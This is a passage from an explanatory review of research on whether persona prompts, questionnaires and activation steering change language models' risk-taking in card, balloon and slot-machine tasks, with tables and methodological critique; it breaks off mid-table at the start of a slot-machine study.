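Suppose a deck has one loss card, a gain of 10 and a loss of 250. With n cards still face down, the next card adds 10 points with probability (n − 1)/n and costs 250 with probability 1/n. The average change is

(10(n − 1) − 250) / n = (10n − 260) / n.

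This is positive while more than 26 cards remain, so a player who wants the most points on average turns six cards. The seventh, turned with 26 cards left, neither gains nor loses points on average. The same calculation gives the average result for any number of cards chosen in advance.

| Cards chosen | Chance of no loss card | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 91% | 4.7 |
| 6 | 81% | 6.6 |
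| 7 | 78% | 6.6 |
| 13 | 59% | 0 |
| 20 | 38% | −21.9 |
| 32 | 0% | −95.0 |

As with the balloon, the best number is the same in both versions. In general, with L loss cards, turning another card pays on average while

n > L × (1 + loss / gain).

Across the 27 combinations of the standard values, the best number of cards to turn over ranges from 0 to 23, and it is 0 in 18 of them. In those 18 decks, each further card adds risk and lowers the average result, whereas each of the first 64 pumps of a balloon adds risk but raises average earnings.

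A high card count can reflect a taste for risk or a poor grasp of the odds. *The assessment of affective decision-making* measured risk taking by the total number of cards and scored the quality of the choices separately. The two scores did not correlate significantly.

### Self-descriptions and card choices

Han and colleagues first checked whether models' ordinary self-descriptions predict how they play. They used the Big Five Inventory and the Self-Regulation Questionnaire, which measures self-control and goal-directed behaviour. Each model rated every statement 27 times, three times for each combination of three temperatures and three brief or empty system prompts.

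The card experiment used 12 instruction-tuned models. Six were small Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo models. The six larger ones were two Llama models, two Qwen models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. On the study's questionnaires, the small models gave steadier answers than their base versions on most traits. Those that scored higher on conscientiousness also scored higher on self-regulation, as is the case in people.

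For the card task, the researchers asked the model once, in advance, how many cards it would turn over. The prompt gave the numbers of good and bad cards and their values, and explained that a bad card ends the game and that the goal was to maximise total points. The model had to answer with only a number from 0 to 32, so it could not write out a calculation, and it could not revise its choice after a safe card.

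Han and colleagues then estimated how each trait relates to the number of cards. Positive values in the table mean that higher trait scores go with more cards. The units appear to be cards per questionnaire point. The self-regulation scale probably has a much wider range than the others, which would make its coefficients look small.

| Trait | Direction expected from people | All 12 models | Small models | Large models |
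|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | More cards | −0.43 | −0.66 | 1.51 |
| Conscientiousness | Fewer cards | 0.76 | −0.31 | 3.54 |
| Extraversion | More cards | −0.66 | −1.89 | 1.05 |
| Agreeableness | Fewer cards | −0.96 | −0.13 | −2.15 |
| Neuroticism | Unclear | −0.79 | −0.32 | 0.01 |
| Self-regulation | Fewer cards | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

None of these estimates is significant at the usual 5 per cent level. When the researchers analysed the Llama and Qwen families separately, only the result for the four Qwen models was significant, with higher self-regulation associated with fewer cards (−0.16, p < 0.001). That matches the human pattern, but Llama's estimate was slightly positive.

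The test included little variation in personality. The 27 runs of each model differed only in things like temperature and whether the prompt called it a helpful assistant, so much of the variation within a model was probably noise. Models differed more from one another, but there were only 12 models. In people, too, questionnaire answers barely predict play on risk tasks.

### Telling models to be disciplined

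Persona prompts create larger differences. Han and colleagues described a self-controlled character in three ways, each taken from earlier research:

- a plain statement that the model is "a character who is disciplined, persistent, goal-oriented";
- an instruction to respond in a way that matches a first-person description with the same words;
- an instruction to adopt that identity and stay strictly in accordance with it.

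Each had three variations, which swapped in words such as "organized" and "focused". The researchers compared the answers with those under the default prompts.

The analysis used logistic regression to try to tell from a model's answers whether it had been given the persona, rather than to estimate how the persona changed the number of cards. Logistic regression estimates how the odds of one of two possibilities change with a score. A coefficient of zero means that the score doesn't help predict whether the model had the persona. The ranges below cover the three ways of prompting.

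| Score used to detect the persona | Coefficient | Change in the odds per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | 2.2 to 2.9 | Multiplied by 9 to 18 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.2 to 4.8 | Multiplied by 67 to 122 |
| Agreeableness | −1.1 to −1.8 | Divided by 3 to 6 |
| Openness | −2.2 to −2.8 | Divided by 9 to 16 |
| Cards chosen | −0.14 to 0.20 | Multiplied by 0.87 to 1.22 |

The persona showed clearly in the models' questionnaire answers but not in their card choices under any of the three prompts. The estimated effects on card choices differed in sign across the prompts. If the persona had made the models more careful, all three should have been negative.

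The paper shows the 95 per cent intervals only in a chart, but each must include zero because none of the card estimates is significant. The intervals are symmetric, so the one around 0.20 must reach at least 0.40, and the one around −0.14 must reach at least −0.28. If the card counts are roughly normally distributed, a coefficient of −0.28 corresponds to a drop of up to about a quarter of a standard deviation. That is about the difference in pumping expected between two people who are two standard deviations apart in sensation seeking. The experiment found no sign of a large change in play, but it could have missed a change as small as the differences associated with personality in people.

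Han and colleagues ran a parallel test with an agreeable persona. It strongly raised self-reported agreeableness, with coefficients of about 3.6 to 4.4. It should also have made models more willing to abandon their answer to a moral dilemma when a user disagreed, but the coefficients for this effect were only −0.05 to 0.32, although at least one was significant. The researchers conclude that persona prompts change how models describe themselves but do not reliably change what they do.

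This could have several explanations in the card task. Self-control may be too broad a trait to predict a particular choice. The models may already follow a fixed calculation, or the questionnaire may mostly repeat the persona's wording. The card task might also be too insensitive to detect a change. A follow-up by mostly the same team tested the first possibility directly and provides some evidence on the others.

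### Asking about the plan

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) replaced broad personality questions with questions about the behaviour itself. They drew on the theory of planned behaviour, which holds that people's intentions depend on their attitude to an action, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have. In people, the intention to do a specific thing correlates about .47 with doing it, whereas a broad trait rarely correlates above .20 with a specific behaviour. Figner and Weber (2011) similarly argue that risk taking is not a single trait and that it depends on the situation, the person and how the two interact.

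The study used 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick. For the card task, each model rated 13 statements from 1 to 7, such as "I intend to follow a loss-averse strategy consistently". In other runs, the statements described a gain-seeking strategy. After rating the statements, the model played 20 rounds, choosing in advance how many cards to turn over in each. The instructions did not tell it to act on its ratings.

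Unlike in the standard game, a loss card wiped out the points from that round as well as imposing a penalty, so the player had more to lose with each card, as with each pump in the balloon task. The penalties were also much smaller than standard, at 50 to 100 points, while gain cards earned 10 to 20.

When the questionnaire and the game were in the same conversation, stated intention correlated .22 with playing in line with the strategy (95 per cent interval .14 to .30). Openness, the most predictive of the Big Five traits tested, correlated .06 with the number of cards turned over (−.07 to .18). More specific questions therefore predicted play better, but the correlation was still about half the usual one between intention and behaviour in people.

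Models differed widely in whether they acted on their stated intentions in this game. The correlation was .78 for Claude Haiku 4.5, around .5 for Qwen3 235B and Mistral Large, and .29 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. None of the other seven models had a significant positive correlation, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was −.21.

The link looked stronger in a further check. Across combinations of model and settings, the difference between a model's intention scores for the two strategies correlated .46 with the difference between the numbers of cards it chose. Using differences removes the effect of a model's general tendency to give high or low ratings, which can hide a link.

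Broad traits did correlate with one difference between models, with those higher in average neuroticism turning fewer cards on average (standardised coefficient 0.63 in the expected direction, p = 0.003). The result comes from 11 models and is one of several such tests, so it needs to be replicated. Still, a questionnaire could help someone choose a cautious model, even if it doesn't predict when that model will play more cautiously than usual.

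### One conversation or two

When the questionnaire and the game are in the same conversation, a model's earlier ratings remain in its context while it plays, so it may simply be continuing what it wrote before. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the two in separate conversations, keeping the temperature, random seed and system prompt the same. They also ran three other tasks that measured whether models give in to a disagreeing user, how they report confidence in factual answers, and whether they sort words by social stereotypes.

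| Task | Big Five, same conversation | Specific questions, same conversation | Specific questions, separate conversations | Separate conversations, with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card task | .06 | .22 | .12 | .10 |
| Giving in to a user | .06 | .47 | −.07 | .09 |
| Reporting confidence | .07 | .67 | .53 | .38 |
| Stereotyped sorting | −.03 | −.59 | −.66 | −.63 |

The figures for the specific questions use intention, except on the confidence task, where they use attitude. The Big Five column uses the best trait for each task.

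Separating the conversations reduced the correlation on the card task by .10, but the 95 per cent interval for the drop runs from −.06 to .26, so the drop could be due to chance. The effects were clearer on the other tasks. The correlation disappeared when models had to resist a disagreeing user, but most of it remained when they reported their confidence.

The negative correlations for stereotyped sorting may partly come from the scoring. The models endorsed unbiased sorting more than fast, intuitive sorting, but sorted in much the same stereotyped way after both sets of questions, so their behaviour matched the strategy they endorsed less. The correlations don't necessarily mean that a stronger intention to be fair makes a model more biased.

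Using the same temperature and seed is also a weak way to link two conversations, because a shared seed does not preserve an attitude to risk between a questionnaire and a card game as a person's character would. The low correlation across separate conversations could partly be because the runs had few lasting differences.

Low repeatability in the card results may limit how strongly self-reports and choices can correlate. Self-reports from matching runs in the two arrangements correlated only .23 on the card task, the lowest of the four tasks, and card choices correlated .41. If noise alone kept these correlations below 1, even a perfect link between self-reports and choices would produce a correlation of about .31, the square root of .23 × .41. The observed .12 is more than a third of that. This estimate is rough, because some of the inconsistency comes from the change of arrangement.

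### Thirty personas

Kocielnik and colleagues then gave models more distinct identities. From PersonaHub, a collection of synthetic characters, they chose 30 short descriptions that differed as much as possible in wording. The characters included a former Olympic discus thrower, a hobbyist potter, a professional racing driver and an older judge who struggles with technology. A model received the same description in the questionnaire and in the game, even when the two took place in separate conversations.

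Giving the models personas, such as a potter, made their self-reports more repeatable. Across the four tasks, the correlation between intention scores from the two arrangements rose from .53 to .67, and the correlation for openness rose from .01 to .61.

On the card task, however, personas hardly changed the correlation between intention and play across separate conversations, which went from .12 to .10 (95 per cent interval for the change −.18 to .13). Personas slightly strengthened the link on the task of resisting a user and weakened it on the confidence task. Across the four tasks, no model that lacked a link across separate conversations gained one from the personas.

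There was one hint of a benefit for broad traits. When the Big Five questionnaire and the card game were in the same conversation, personas raised the correlation between openness and the number of cards from .06 to .21. This rise was significant in one statistical test but not in another, so the researchers treat it as suggestive.

A description such as "former Olympic discus thrower" gives no clear prediction about how many cards to turn, so the test measured only whether self-reports and choices vary together across personas. It did not repeat the self-control experiment, because it could not show whether a more disciplined character plays more carefully.

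### How far card choices can move

The follow-up provides strong evidence that models can change how they play the card task. The questions before the game had a large effect, even though they didn't tell the model how to play.

| What came before the game | Average cards chosen per round |
|---|---|
| Questions about a loss-averse strategy | 8.1 |
| Nothing, because the questions were in a separate conversation | 8.9 |
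| Big Five questionnaire | 13.2 |
| Questions about a gain-seeking strategy | 18.9 |

The average can rise from 8 to 19 cards, so the general claim that card choices can't reflect a change in a model's approach no longer holds. The earlier version of the game, which had a single question, an explicit goal and different rules, could still be insensitive to such changes.

Filling in the Big Five questionnaire was associated with about four extra cards per round, which is surprising because the questionnaire doesn't mention cards or strategies. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that rating oneself brings traits or values into the conversation and affects what follows. Whatever the cause, researchers who want to measure a model's usual play should keep the questionnaire out of the conversation.

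Questions about a gain-seeking strategy also give the model a much clearer hint than the word "disciplined" does. Someone who has just rated the statement "I intend to follow a gain-seeking strategy" can guess what kind of play the researchers have in mind. "Disciplined" is less clear because a disciplined person could turn over few cards out of restraint, or calculate the best number and stick to it. Researchers have also tried steering a model's internal activations on the same card task, which avoids describing a character in words.

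### A calculation that no persona should change

The original prompt asked models to maximise total points. The number of cards that does this depends on the deck, not the player's personality. A "goal-oriented" persona might make a model follow the instruction more closely, which could lead it to turn more cards if it normally stops too early, or fewer if it normally goes too far. Across 12 models, these changes could cancel out, and the experiment would find no overall effect even if every model had responded to the persona.

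The follow-up allows a rough check of how close models come to the best number. Under its rules, a player who chooses k cards wins k times the gain if all of them are safe and otherwise pays the penalty. The average result is

P(k) × (gain × k + penalty) − penalty,

where P(k) is the chance that k cards are all safe. With two loss cards, a gain of 15 and a penalty of 75, the best choice is 7 cards, which earns about 34 points on average. Choosing 19 loses about 18. The best number ranges from 0 to 15 across the 27 possible decks and averages about 8 if every deck is equally common.

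Without any questions beforehand, the models averaged 8.9 cards, which is close to that figure. They may have calculated the best number, or they may have chosen about 9 cards whatever the deck. They had to answer with a single number, so they could not write out any working. Comparing a model's choice with the best number for each deck could distinguish the two explanations, but Kocielnik and colleagues varied the decks and reported only the average over all 20 rounds.

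Their results do show that models don't always choose the best number of cards. After the gain-seeking questions, the models chose far more cards than would earn the most points. However, the follow-up prompt did not ask them to maximise points, and a model told to do so might not be swayed by the questions. An experiment could test this by running a disciplined and a reckless persona, each with and without the stated goal. If the two personas differed only when the prompt left out the goal, the original instruction to maximise points would have hidden the persona's effect.

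### Words shared by the persona and the questionnaire

The persona's strong effect on the questionnaires may show little more than reading comprehension. A model whose prompt describes it as disciplined, organised and focused can easily agree with conscientiousness items such as "does a thorough job" and "a reliable worker". This would explain why the persona raised conscientiousness even more clearly than self-regulation, its intended target.

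But repeated wording can't account for all the changes, because the persona also lowered openness and agreeableness, which its keywords don't mention. It did so even though models with higher self-regulation tended to score higher on both under the default prompts. The models seem to have inferred these changes from a stereotype in which a disciplined person is also rather rigid and less warm. Even so, a model can predict how such a character would answer a questionnaire without predicting how the character would play cards.

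The PersonaHub test provides only indirect evidence on this. Descriptions of potters and judges share few words with the questionnaires, yet they made the models' answers more consistent, so a persona can shape self-reports without repeating the questions. The follow-up did not compare descriptions that shared the questionnaire's wording with equivalent ones that avoided it, so we can't tell from it how much of the original effect came from the wording.

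A cleaner test would describe self-control through a person's habits, without using words such as "disciplined". The character might save part of every pay packet, finish work before it is due and leave a casino on reaching a spending limit. If questionnaire scores rose much less than before, shared wording would explain much of the original result. The experiment should also include a version without the casino detail. Otherwise, a drop in the number of cards turned over might only show that the model had applied the casino rule to the card game.

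## Thrill-seeking in the balloon task: questionnaire answers and pumps

A questionnaire and a game are different prompts, so they may put a model in quite different internal states. That alone could explain why a persona changes a model's self-description more than its play. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (October 2026), Kocielnik, Song and colleagues tested this by changing the model's internal activity in the same way during the questionnaire and the game. They used the balloon task as well as the card task, and derived one of the changes from descriptions of a thrill-seeker.

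The thrill-seeking change raised the models' scores on at least one self-report measure of risk taking but had no detectable effect on how many pumps they chose. This is the most direct evidence available on thrill-seeking and the BART in language models. But the balloon measure was crude, and the same descriptions seem to have affected play somewhat when the researchers gave them as ordinary prompts.

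### How steering works

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations, which the next layers use and add to. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations to shift the model's output without changing the prompt.

To make the thrill-seeking vector, the researchers wrote five pairs of opposite descriptions. Four pairs follow the parts of sensation seeking that the psychologist Marvin Zuckerman distinguished:

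- seeking thrills and adventure, such as fast and dangerous sports;
- wanting new experiences and an unconventional life;
- being disinhibited, with a taste for parties and gambling;
- getting bored easily.

The fifth pair contrasts someone who takes risks in many areas of life with someone who avoids them.

The researchers combined each description with 16 snippets of neutral text, ran the model and recorded its activations at the last token. At each of the chosen layers, they then calculated

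v = average activations with the thrill-seeking descriptions − average activations with the cautious ones.

Subtracting removes what the two sets have in common, such as the neutral text, and leaves what differs between them. The researchers scaled v to a length of 1 and added it to the activations while the model answered a question:

new activations = old activations + α × σ × v.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the model's usual activations along this direction, and α is the dose. Most experiments used a dose of 1, which shifts the activations by one standard deviation at each of eight or nine middle layers. The researchers ran every test once with the vector added and once with it subtracted. The *swing* is the difference between the two scores.

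Any push of this size might disturb a model's answers, so the researchers also tried eight random directions in each model. They used the standard deviation of the random swings as their unit, the *control SD*. A vector beat the random control only if its average swing was more than 3.5 control SDs from the random average, in the expected direction. They averaged each result over 20 conditions, which varied the wording, the layers and the model's assigned role, such as makeup artist or software developer.

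### Four sources of steering vectors

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues compared nine methods of making a vector, based on four kinds of material:

- **Task instructions.** One method contrasts commands to take as much or as little risk as possible in the game. The other contrasts intentions to follow a gain-seeking or a loss-averse strategy.
- **The model's own choices.** The researchers showed the model many versions of a task and ranked them by how many pumps or cards it favoured. They then compared its activations on the high and low halves of the ranking. A second method trained a simple classifier to tell the halves apart.
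- **Risk traits.** These are the thrill-seeking descriptions, a set based on the areas of life in the DOSPERT, and a "risk-seeking and bold" character.
- **Big Five profiles.** Both methods describe someone open, outgoing and calm but careless and disagreeable, a combination that goes with risk taking in people. Neither mentions risk.

The models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B. With 7 to 8 billion parameters, they are small by 2026 standards. Steering requires access to a model's activations, which companies don't provide for their most capable models.

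Each model answered two questionnaires, the DOSPERT and a Big Five inventory that the researchers scored for the risk-taking profile. Both games used the stated-in-advance format. For the BART, the prompt gave the reward per pump, explained that the balloon would burst at an unknown point and asked for a number of pumps. The researchers didn't have the model write an answer. They read off the probability it gave to each possible number and calculated

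score = ln(probability of more than half the maximum ÷ probability of half or less).

This quantity is a *log-odds*. It is 0 when the two outcomes are equally likely, and a rise of 0.69 doubles the odds of going past the halfway point.

### Traits changed the self-reports but not the pumps

The table gives the results at the standard dose. A test is one vector in one model on one task or questionnaire. The last two columns give the median swing in control SDs.

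| Source of the vector | Play tests that beat the random control | Play | Self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 11 of 16 | 6.2 | 6.9 on the Big Five, 33.4 on the DOSPERT |
| Model's own choices | 16 of 16 | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Risk traits | 0 of 24 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 0 of 16 | 0.4 | 8.9 |

The trait and Big Five vectors beat the random control in 31 of their combined 40 self-report tests but in none of their 40 play tests. Twenty of those play tests used the balloon task, including the tests of the thrill-seeking vector in all four models.

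The thrill-seeking vector didn't raise every measure of self-reported risk taking either. It increased the Big Five risk profile by at least 6.6 control SDs in all four models. On the DOSPERT, whose questions are directly about risky activities, it had a comparable effect in Llama and Ministral but not in Qwen or OLMo.

Weak steering can't easily explain the lack of an effect on pumping. The researchers raised the dose as high as 8, and the average effects of the trait and Big Five vectors on play stayed between 0 and 1.3 control SDs. At doses of 3 and above, a few individual vectors increased risk taking, nearly always on the BART. The vector based on the DOSPERT areas did so in three models, for instance. The thrill-seeking vector didn't increase risk taking at any dose, and high doses of it made Qwen's card play more cautious.

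These results are stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one. The median effects of 0.7 and 0.4 control SDs are slightly positive, with 95 per cent intervals that exclude zero, but they are well within the range of effects from random directions. Sensation seeking correlates only weakly with pumping in people too, so a human-sized influence might not pass this test. The control SD measures how much random pushes disturb a model, and there is no way to convert it into the standard deviations used for people.

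### The model's own choices

Steering can change the balloon score. Vectors built from the models' own balloon choices beat the random control in all eight tests. However, they had almost no effect on the card task, and vectors built from card choices had little effect on the balloon task. The table shows how far each vector moved the log-odds of going past halfway.

| Vector | Effect on the balloon task | Effect on the card task |
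|---|---|---|
| High minus low choices, from the BART | 1.63 | 0.03 |
| High minus low choices, from cards | 0.12 | 0.85 |
| Classifier, from the BART | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Classifier, from cards | 0.09 | 1.77 |

On average, the vectors kept only 7 per cent of their effect when the researchers applied them to the other task (95 per cent interval 3 to 13). Vectors that captured a general willingness to take risks should have affected both games, so these may represent something as narrow as a tendency to answer certain balloon questions with a high number.

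The largest balloon effect, 1.63, multiplies the odds of going past halfway by about five. This would raise a 31 per cent chance with the vector subtracted to about 69 per cent with it added, or a 2 per cent chance to about 10 per cent.

The vectors that moved play and those that moved self-reports were nearly perpendicular. This alone is weak evidence of separate mechanisms, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. As a better test, the researchers removed from the vectors that moved play whatever they shared with the vectors that moved self-reports. The task-instruction vectors kept 97 per cent of their effect on play, and the own-choice vectors kept 92 per cent. The researchers could also push self-reports and choices in opposite directions.

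The separation is only partial. When the researchers also removed the own-choice directions from the model's activations throughout its processing, the task-instruction vectors kept only 29 per cent of their effect on the questionnaires. Play and self-report may therefore share some later steps, such as those that turn a steering signal into a number.

### Telling a model to pump a lot

Only the task instructions clearly changed both play and self-reports. A general attitude to risk would explain this, but so would the wording, because the command to take maximum risks also tells the model to make as many pumps as possible, which is an instruction to give a large number.

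Kocielnik, Song and colleagues therefore built 12 control vectors from surface features such as quantities, number words and questionnaire formats. One came from contrasting "Always make many pumps" with "few pumps", prompts that did not mention risk. It moved the BART score by 1.5, compared with 0.55 for the vector from the risk command. When they removed all 12 features from the task-instruction vectors, 32 per cent of those vectors' effect on play remained (95 per cent interval 18 to 47). Removing the quantity cues caused most of the reduction.

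Even the 32 per cent may be too high. That average gives more weight to precise estimates, and the researchers' two other averaging methods give 14 and 17 per cent. The remaining effect did not exceed that of the random control at any dose.

How much of this wording counts as a confound is debatable. In the balloon task, taking more risk means making more pumps, so an instruction to take more risk has to imply a larger number. The researchers acknowledge that the quantity cues may be part of the intended strategy. Removing them shows that the vectors depended heavily on the idea of a large number, but it can't show that the model misunderstood the instruction. A game in which the riskier choice was the smaller number would distinguish risk from quantity, because a vector for risk should lower the answer while a vector for quantity should still raise it.

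The trait vectors depended less on surface features. They kept about two thirds of their effect on self-reports after the researchers removed the same 12 features. The researchers also built a vector for agreeing with the DOSPERT's own items. It was almost perpendicular to the vector from the DOSPERT-based descriptions, so those descriptions seem to do more than prompt agreement with particular questions. Prompted agreement is a more plausible explanation for one of the Big Five profiles, whose wording overlaps heavily with the Big Five inventory.

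### The same descriptions as ordinary prompts

Most people who give a model a personality do it with a prompt. The researchers therefore also took the descriptions behind seven of the vectors and gave them to the models as system prompts. They summarised each result as a *behavioural share*,

b / (|b| + |s|),

where b is the change in play and s is the change in self-report. A share of 0.5 means that both changed equally, 1 means that only play changed, and a negative share means that play moved in the wrong direction.

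| Prompt | Play measured on | Qwen | OLMo | Llama | Ministral | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command to take or avoid risk with balloons | BART | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Intention to follow a risky or careful balloon strategy | BART | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Thrill-seeking descriptions | Both games | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Descriptions based on the DOSPERT | Both games | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
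| Big Five profile | Both games | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The first two rows cover play on the BART alone. Commands and intentions about the BART changed pumping about as much as they changed self-reports. The study gives no separate BART figure for the thrill-seeking prompt, but across both games the prompt changed self-reports about seven times as much as play.

Play can change even when the share is small, because the share compares the change in the play score with the change in the self-report score. Suppose the thrill-seeking prompt raised the self-report score by 4. A share of 0.13 would then mean that the prompt also raised the play score by about 0.6, enough to raise a 20 per cent chance of going past halfway to about 31 per cent. The share would be the same if both changes were a tenth as large.

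Prompts also had far stronger effects than steering. At the standard dose, the thrill-seeking vector had about 1 per cent of the prompt's effect on play and 6 per cent of its effect on self-reports. Even at a dose of 8, the figures were 7 and 21 per cent. We therefore can't infer from the steering results how much a thrill-seeking persona changes play.

All 12 shares for the trait and Big Five prompts are positive, so each of these prompts moved play towards more risk in every model. These aren't 12 independent results, because the descriptions overlap and there are only four models. But the pattern is more consistent than in the earlier card experiment, where the estimated effect of a self-controlled persona changed sign with the wording. The most likely interpretation is that a thrill-seeking prompt makes small models play somewhat more boldly and describe themselves as much bolder than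 they play. The study doesn't report whether the change in play was large enough to matter, or whether it appeared on the BART.

### What the halfway score misses

The play score uses only the total probability above and below half the maximum number of pumps. The paper doesn't state that maximum, so this example assumes 64. The next table shows imaginary models that each give probability to only two answers.

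| Probabilities | Average pumps | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 98% on 5 pumps, 2% on 50 | 5.9 | −3.9 |
| 98% on 20 pumps, 2% on 50 | 20.6 | −3.9 |
| 98% on 31 pumps, 2% on 50 | 31.4 | −3.9 |
| 90% on 5 pumps, 10% on 50 | 9.5 | −2.2 |

The change in score can be out of proportion to the change in pumps. A thrill-seeking persona that moved a model from the first row to the second would more than triple its pumps without changing its score. Moving it from the first row to the fourth would add fewer than four pumps but raise the score by 1.7, slightly more than the strongest balloon vector raised it.

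The score would work better if models spread their probability smoothly around a single number of pumps. With a bell curve and a standard deviation of 5 pumps, moving the centre from 5 to 20 would raise the chance of going past 32 from about 1 in 50 million to 1 in 160, so the log-odds would rise sharply. But a model may well concentrate its probability on a few round numbers, and then the score could fail as it does in the table.

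The halfway point is also poorly suited to detecting differences like those between people. On a balloon with a maximum of 128 pumps, people who are very low and very high in sensation seeking are expected to differ by eight pumps. If one usually stops at 26 and the other at 34, both are far below halfway. The researchers could calculate the average number of pumps from the same probabilities, as they did when ranking the tasks for the own-choice vectors. Reporting this average for every vector and prompt would show whether the trait descriptions changed pumping below the halfway point.

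### Four per cent of the answers

The BART probabilities have a separate problem. Valid answers had to be bare numbers, and the models rarely replied to the BART with just a number, so they gave valid answers only 4 per cent of their probability, compared with 98 per cent on the card task. The researchers discarded the other 96 per cent and rescaled the 4 per cent to add up to one.

They argue that this doesn't affect comparisons within the BART, since the figure stayed about the same as the dose changed. But a stable 4 per cent can still be unrepresentative. A model might favour 10 pumps when it answers with a bare number and 25 when it begins with "I would". If a persona changed only the longer answers, the score wouldn't reflect the change. Researchers could check by letting the models finish their sentences and extracting the number, or by starting the answer for them so that a number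 must come next.

The balloon measure can detect a change, since the own-choice vectors moved it strongly. But the researchers built those vectors from similar bare-number probabilities on the same task, so they were well suited to changing that 4 per cent, an advantage that a thrill-seeking description lacks. The card task is better evidence that the trait vectors don't affect play, because nearly all its probability is on valid answers, although it uses the same halfway score.

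### One number and no bursts

Having the model state its number of pumps in advance leaves out much of what might make a thrill-seeker play differently. Being easily bored can't matter in a task that has only one question. Disinhibition might lead a player to pump past a planned stopping point, but this format doesn't allow that. No balloons burst either, so the study can't show whether a thrill-seeking model returns to risky play sooner after a burst than a cautious one does.

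One advantage of the format is that every answer comes before any outcome, so luck on the first few balloons can't make one persona look bolder than another. The study can therefore help show whether a trait changes a model's initial plan for a balloon, but not how it changes play across a whole game.

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues acknowledge that they measured single decisions in mid-sized models. Larger models might be better at working out how a thrill-seeker would behave in an unfamiliar game, but they might also be better at calculating the best number of pumps and ignoring the personality.

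### Traits, reasons and intentions

Two other studies suggest that whether a disposition changes a model's choices depends on how researchers describe it. In *Your LLM, Your Style*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,200 scenarios covering 20 patterns of behaviour, including sensation seeking. Each scenario offered two sensible courses of action. The models' choices differed from their questionnaire answers on the same patterns by an average of 22.7 percentage points.

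They also built steering vectors, but used reasons for choosing each option in a concrete situation instead of descriptions of a person. These vectors shifted choices in new scenarios across several families of open models. Vectors built from the final responses were more likely to cause unrelated changes, such as a dismissive tone. Reasons for acting may therefore connect a trait to behaviour better than descriptions of a person do.

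However, the scenarios were an easier test than the balloon task. The researchers wrote each pair of options to express the two sides of a pattern, so a model steered towards sensation seeking could recognise the matching option. In the balloon task, the options are only numbers of pumps, so the model has to work out that a thrill-seeker would choose 40 rather than 15.

The experiment closest to repeated play with a persona uses a foraging game. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B, roughly nine times the size of the models in the steering study, choose among nine locations. The reward was the square of the location's number, so location 3 earned 9 points and location 7 earned 49. Predators were more likely to attack at higher-numbered locations, and the model lost 10 points for each attack. It first played 120 rounds alone, in which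 it had to learn the danger from experience, and then played a second stage with a partner.

The personas stated an attitude to risk and an intention to seek or avoid it. The results below come from the second half of the solo rounds.

| Player | Average location | Rounds with an attack | Points per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious persona | 3.11 | 14.5% | 7.7 |
| Neutral persona | 4.45 | 26.6% | 12.1 |
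| Bold persona | 7.18 | 58.1% | 14.7 |
| No persona | 4.26 | 23.8% | 11.6 |
| People | 4.94 | 32.7% | 11.4 |

The bold and cautious personas were about four locations apart, roughly three times the standard deviation among people. A persona can therefore make a large difference in a repeated game with feedback. This difference isn't typical, because the researchers tested eight personas and kept three that played very differently.

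The game also differs from the BART in that each round is a single choice, and going further doesn't put points already earned in that round at risk. The bold persona earned the most points despite being attacked in more than half its rounds, so it had little reason to become more careful. In the BART, a persona that aimed for too many pumps would lose money and have a reason to stop sooner.

In the paired stage of Okada and colleagues' study, human partners who had chosen the same location retreated by 0.36 of a location more on the next round after an attack than after a successful harvest. For models with personas, the difference was only 0.04. The researchers suggest that personas may make play more rigid. A thrill-seeking persona in the BART might likewise both raise the number of pumps and weaken the response to bursts, and an average over all balloons could not separate the two effects.

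The personas may have changed play so much because of their wording. They stated an intention to take or avoid risk, so they were more like the balloon intentions in the steering study than a description of someone who loves skydiving. The balloon intentions also changed pumping substantially when used as prompts. However, the studies also differed in model size, game and how they measured play, so this explanation needs a direct test.

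### The missing balloon experiment

No published study appears to have given a model a sensation-seeking persona and had it play the BART pump by pump. MindGym has a suitable game, but Cao and colleagues varied the models' memory rather than their personality.

A direct experiment could use thrill-seeking, cautious and unrelated personas of similar length, plus one that states an intention to pump boldly. The models would play full games and answer the questionnaire in a separate conversation. Researchers would record the pumps on every balloon and compare play before and after bursts. If the thrill-seeking persona raised questionnaire scores but only the stated intention raised pumping, the models would be failing to turn the trait into decisions. If both raised pumping, the halfway score had probably hidden a real effect.

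The experiment could be fairly small. About 55 games per persona would give an 80 per cent chance of a significant result if the thrill-seeking and cautious personas differed by a human-sized 8 pumps, with a standard deviation of 15 between games. Fewer games would be enough for models that play more consistently than people. The games should allow written reasoning, though, because if a model already stops after three pumps, a cautious persona has almost no room to stop sooner.

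## Slot machines: wealth personas and the decision to stop

Slot-machine experiments come close to the missing balloon experiment, because the model sees the result of every round and decides whether to go on. But each pump of a balloon risks all the money earned on it, whereas a slot-machine player risks only the amount bet and can keep going for a long time on small bets. In two slot-machine studies, prompts that described money and goals more than character greatly changed how the models played.

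### Rich, middle-income and poor players

Dubedy (2026), in *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 play as a rich, middle-income or poor person, each with a starting balance and a goal. The study is a single-author preprint and covers only this model.

| Persona | Balance | Goal in the prompt | Average rounds | Median rounds | Average stated risk (0–100) |
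|---|---|---|---|---|---|
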